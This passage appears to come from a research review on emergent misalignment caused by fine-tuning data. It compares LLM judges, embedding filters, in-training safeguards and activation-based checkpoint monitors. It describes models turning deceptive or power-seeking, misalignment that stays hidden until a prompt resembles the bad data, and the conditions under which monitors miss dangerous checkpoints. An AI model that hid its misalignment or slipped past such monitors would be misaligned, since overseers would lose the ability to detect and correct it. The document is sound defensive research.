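Some answers look misaligned because the model lacks knowledge or has picked up a style from its training data. An answer that it is safe to push a metal rod into one hole of a socket may reflect malice, or just a poor grasp of electricity. A model fine-tuned on fiction may answer a serious question about diving in the voice of a comic narrator, and a judge may mark the answer as harmful. In EMERGE, Ministral-3-14B had the largest increase in misbehaviour but also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability, so part of the increase may reflect lost competence. Researchers should measure ability and coherence alongside misalignment, and read some of the answers themselves.

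Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two odd but harmless datasets, one of unpopular tastes and one of toilet-related answers. A judge rated 5.88% of the first model's coherent answers and 4.52% of the second's as misaligned. Gupta and colleagues treat these rates as a baseline for the effect of unusual data, whereas Woodruff treats unpopular tastes as a cause of real misalignment. Under either interpretation, a researcher who compares a filtered model only with the original model could mistake an effect of unusual data in general for an effect of the remaining bad examples.

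### How far to trust the judge

LLM judges add errors. Li and colleagues scored 200 answers by hand, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with GPT-5.4's. On another 1,000 answers, GPT-5.4's scores had about the same average correlation with those of two other language models. Li and colleagues conclude that the judge is reliable. That seems generous for single answers, because a correlation of 0.60 means one ranking accounts for only 36% of the variance in the other.

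Domingues and colleagues used two judges and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.80 between the judges but only about 0.60 between the judges and a human annotator, on a sample that deliberately included many difficult answers, so the judges' agreement with each other may partly reflect shared mistakes. On deception, which showed the largest change in nine of the 13 datasets, agreement with the human was only 0.44 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. These figures are rough because they come from about 20 answers per behaviour and one annotator.

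The choice of judge and threshold can also change the measured misalignment rate. When Gupta and colleagues scored the same answers with different judge models and slightly different threshold rules, the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A filter that appeared to reduce misalignment from 12% to 4% might have done nothing if the two figures came from studies that scored answers differently.

Comparisons made with a single judge are safer. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* varied the threshold from 50 to 90 across three tasks and four models. The rates changed, but the pattern before and after fine-tuning stayed the same. Averaging over many answers reduces random errors but doesn't remove a consistent bias. For example, if a judge mistakes swearing for malice, a filter that removes profanity will appear to prevent misalignment.

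### What developers can use embeddings for

A developer can use embedding similarity to search a new dataset for near-duplicates of known bad data, such as copies, translations and light paraphrases of harmful advice that has already misaligned another model. The search will also return corrected versions of the same texts, so someone still has to read the results before deleting anything. The developer should set the similarity threshold using ordinary texts from the new dataset, because baseline scores vary widely between encoders.

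Embeddings can also group a dataset by topic, which helps developers choose examples to review. Suppose 100 of 100,000 examples belong to an unexpected group, such as recipes in a dataset meant for customer support. A random sample of 500 examples has a 39% chance of including any of them. If the developer divides the dataset into 100 clusters and reads five examples from each, the sample will include the group as long as it forms its own cluster. This method doesn't require harmful reference examples, but whoever reads the sample has to recognise the problem.

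The third use is to choose examples for closer review. In the base-rate example, the developer could have an LLM judge review the 10,700 flagged examples instead of deleting them all. Suppose the judge correctly identifies 95% of the harmful examples and mislabels 1% of the harmless ones as harmful.

| Method | Examples the judge reads | Harmless examples lost | Harmful examples left |
|---|---|---|---|
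| Embedding filter alone | 0 | 9,900 | 200 |
| Embedding filter, then judge | 10,700 | 99 | 240 |
| Judge alone | 100,000 | 990 | 50 |

Adding the judge saves almost all the harmless examples that the embedding filter alone would have removed. But the judge alone leaves far fewer harmful examples than the two together, so the embedding filter is worth using only if running the judge on every example costs too much.

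Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much larger two-stage review, though it didn't involve embeddings or training data. To find cases where its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, Anthropic first scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, about 2% of the total. Internet access is a sensible first criterion because a model can hardly reach an outside system without it. Similarity to known bad text is a weaker criterion because data can misalign a model without resembling any known example.

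### Safeguards during training

Developers can also change the training process so that harmful examples do less damage, without having to identify those examples. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) compared several such safeguards on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice.

One safeguard adds a KL penalty, which grows as the model's next-token probabilities move away from the original model's. Another adds an "evil" persona vector to the activations during training and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already pushes the model towards bad answers, fitting the data requires less change to the weights in that direction.

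The researchers' own method, Interleaving++, mixes in ordinary conversations that misaligned models find especially hard to predict. It scores each conversation by

(L_mis − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε),

where L_mis is the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models on the answer, L_aligned is the loss of the aligned model, and ε is a small constant that stops very low losses from dominating. The developer removes refusals, which otherwise make the model less coherent, and adds the highest-scoring conversations to the training data.

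Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, instead target features inside the model. They compare the original model with a deliberately misaligned copy and use a sparse autoencoder to find about 20 features that can both cause misalignment and reverse it. During fine-tuning, they add a penalty whenever one of these features moves beyond its value in the original model in the harmful direction. For features that increase with misalignment, the penalty is

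λ Σₖ max(0, zₖ − zₖ⁰)²,

where zₖ is the activity of feature k in the model being trained, zₖ⁰ is its activity in the original, and λ sets the strength. Features found with bad financial advice also reduced misalignment when the training data came from six other domains, including health, law and vulnerable code.

| Safeguard | Average reduction in misalignment | Main drawback | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
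| KL penalty | 91.5% | Can block harmless learning | Negligible |
| Persona vector | 96.6% | Can ruin reinforcement learning | Less than one GPU-hour, once |
| Interleaving++ | 94.3% | More incoherent answers than with the other two methods above | 5% more training data, and scoring the candidate conversations once |
| BLOCK-EM | 93% | Misalignment returns with longer training | A sparse autoencoder, a misaligned model, and running the original model at every training step |

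The first three figures are for Qwen2.5-7B, with one training run per setting. The last is for Llama-3.1-8B on other datasets, so small differences between the figures mean little. The drawbacks are easier to compare. With the KL penalty, the model failed to learn arithmetic with redefined operators, scoring 0% to 1% where ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38%. It did learn to answer questions in Faroese, a more realistic task. Reinforcement learning raised a smaller model's accuracy on maths problems from 66% to 91%, but with the persona vector, accuracy stayed at 66% or fell to 38%, depending on the vector's strength.

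BLOCK-EM increased incoherent answers by 2.72 percentage points and reduced performance on the training task by 4.14%. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties, apparently because other features began to produce it. Also blocking some of those features reduced misalignment again.

These safeguards complement a filter but don't replace it. With Interleaving++, a model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to only 1.48% of general questions but 52% of medical ones. Kaczér and colleagues count this as a success because they want customers to be able to teach a model narrow behaviour they choose, but a developer who had included the bad advice by accident would consider it a failure. Testing on general questions may also miss some of the misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing in helpful conversations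 can hide misalignment until a prompt resembles the bad data, and Interleaving++ adds similar conversations.

### Monitoring checkpoints

Another option is to save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during fine-tuning and stop before it becomes misaligned. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), researchers saved a checkpoint every five steps while fine-tuning models on insecure code. On average, 93% of task learning happened before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven cases with misalignment, stopping early avoided it entirely and kept at least 90% of task performance. Seven cases is a small sample, and finding the right point to stop requires testing every checkpoint.

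Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, make that test cheaper by reading activations instead of generating and judging answers. They first find seven directions in the original model's activations, for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. Every ten training steps, they run the model on 115 neutral prompts, average the activations, and compute

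Δsₜ = (h̄ₖ − h̄₀) · dₜ,

where h̄ₖ is the average at checkpoint k, h̄₀ is the average before fine-tuning and dₜ is the direction for trait t. A classifier trained on earlier fine-tuning runs turns the seven changes into a predicted misalignment rate and raises an alarm above 6%.

On 468 checkpoints from three new datasets, the monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the safe ones. All the false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous. The monitor uses directions chosen for their relevance to safety. With seven directions for general properties such as formality, humour and warmth instead, it missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints.

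The researchers also ran the kind of matched test that should be used on embedding filters. They fine-tuned four models on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on harmless answers to the same prompts. In Llama, the harmless answers moved the seven readings 72% as far as the dangerous ones did, so judging by the size of the change alone would be misleading. The full monitor still missed only 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints, with 0.9% false alarms.

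In 16 of 24 dangerous runs, the alarm came at the same checkpoint as the misalignment. It came earlier in four runs and later in the other four. A developer would therefore usually have to go back to a previous checkpoint, and would still not know which examples had caused the problem.

Once the monitor is set up, each check takes little computation, but to set it up, Nghiem and colleagues had to do 48 fine-tuning runs and measure the behaviour of 624 checkpoints. Its accuracy also depends on the data it learns from. When they left all harmful-advice datasets out of the set-up, the monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints, but when they left out extreme sports as well, it missed 68.0%. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that it had not learned from, it missed every dangerous checkpoint. After new set-up runs on that model, it missed 16.4%. The monitor also failed when fine-tuning started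 from a model that was already misaligned, and setting it up again didn't make it reliable.
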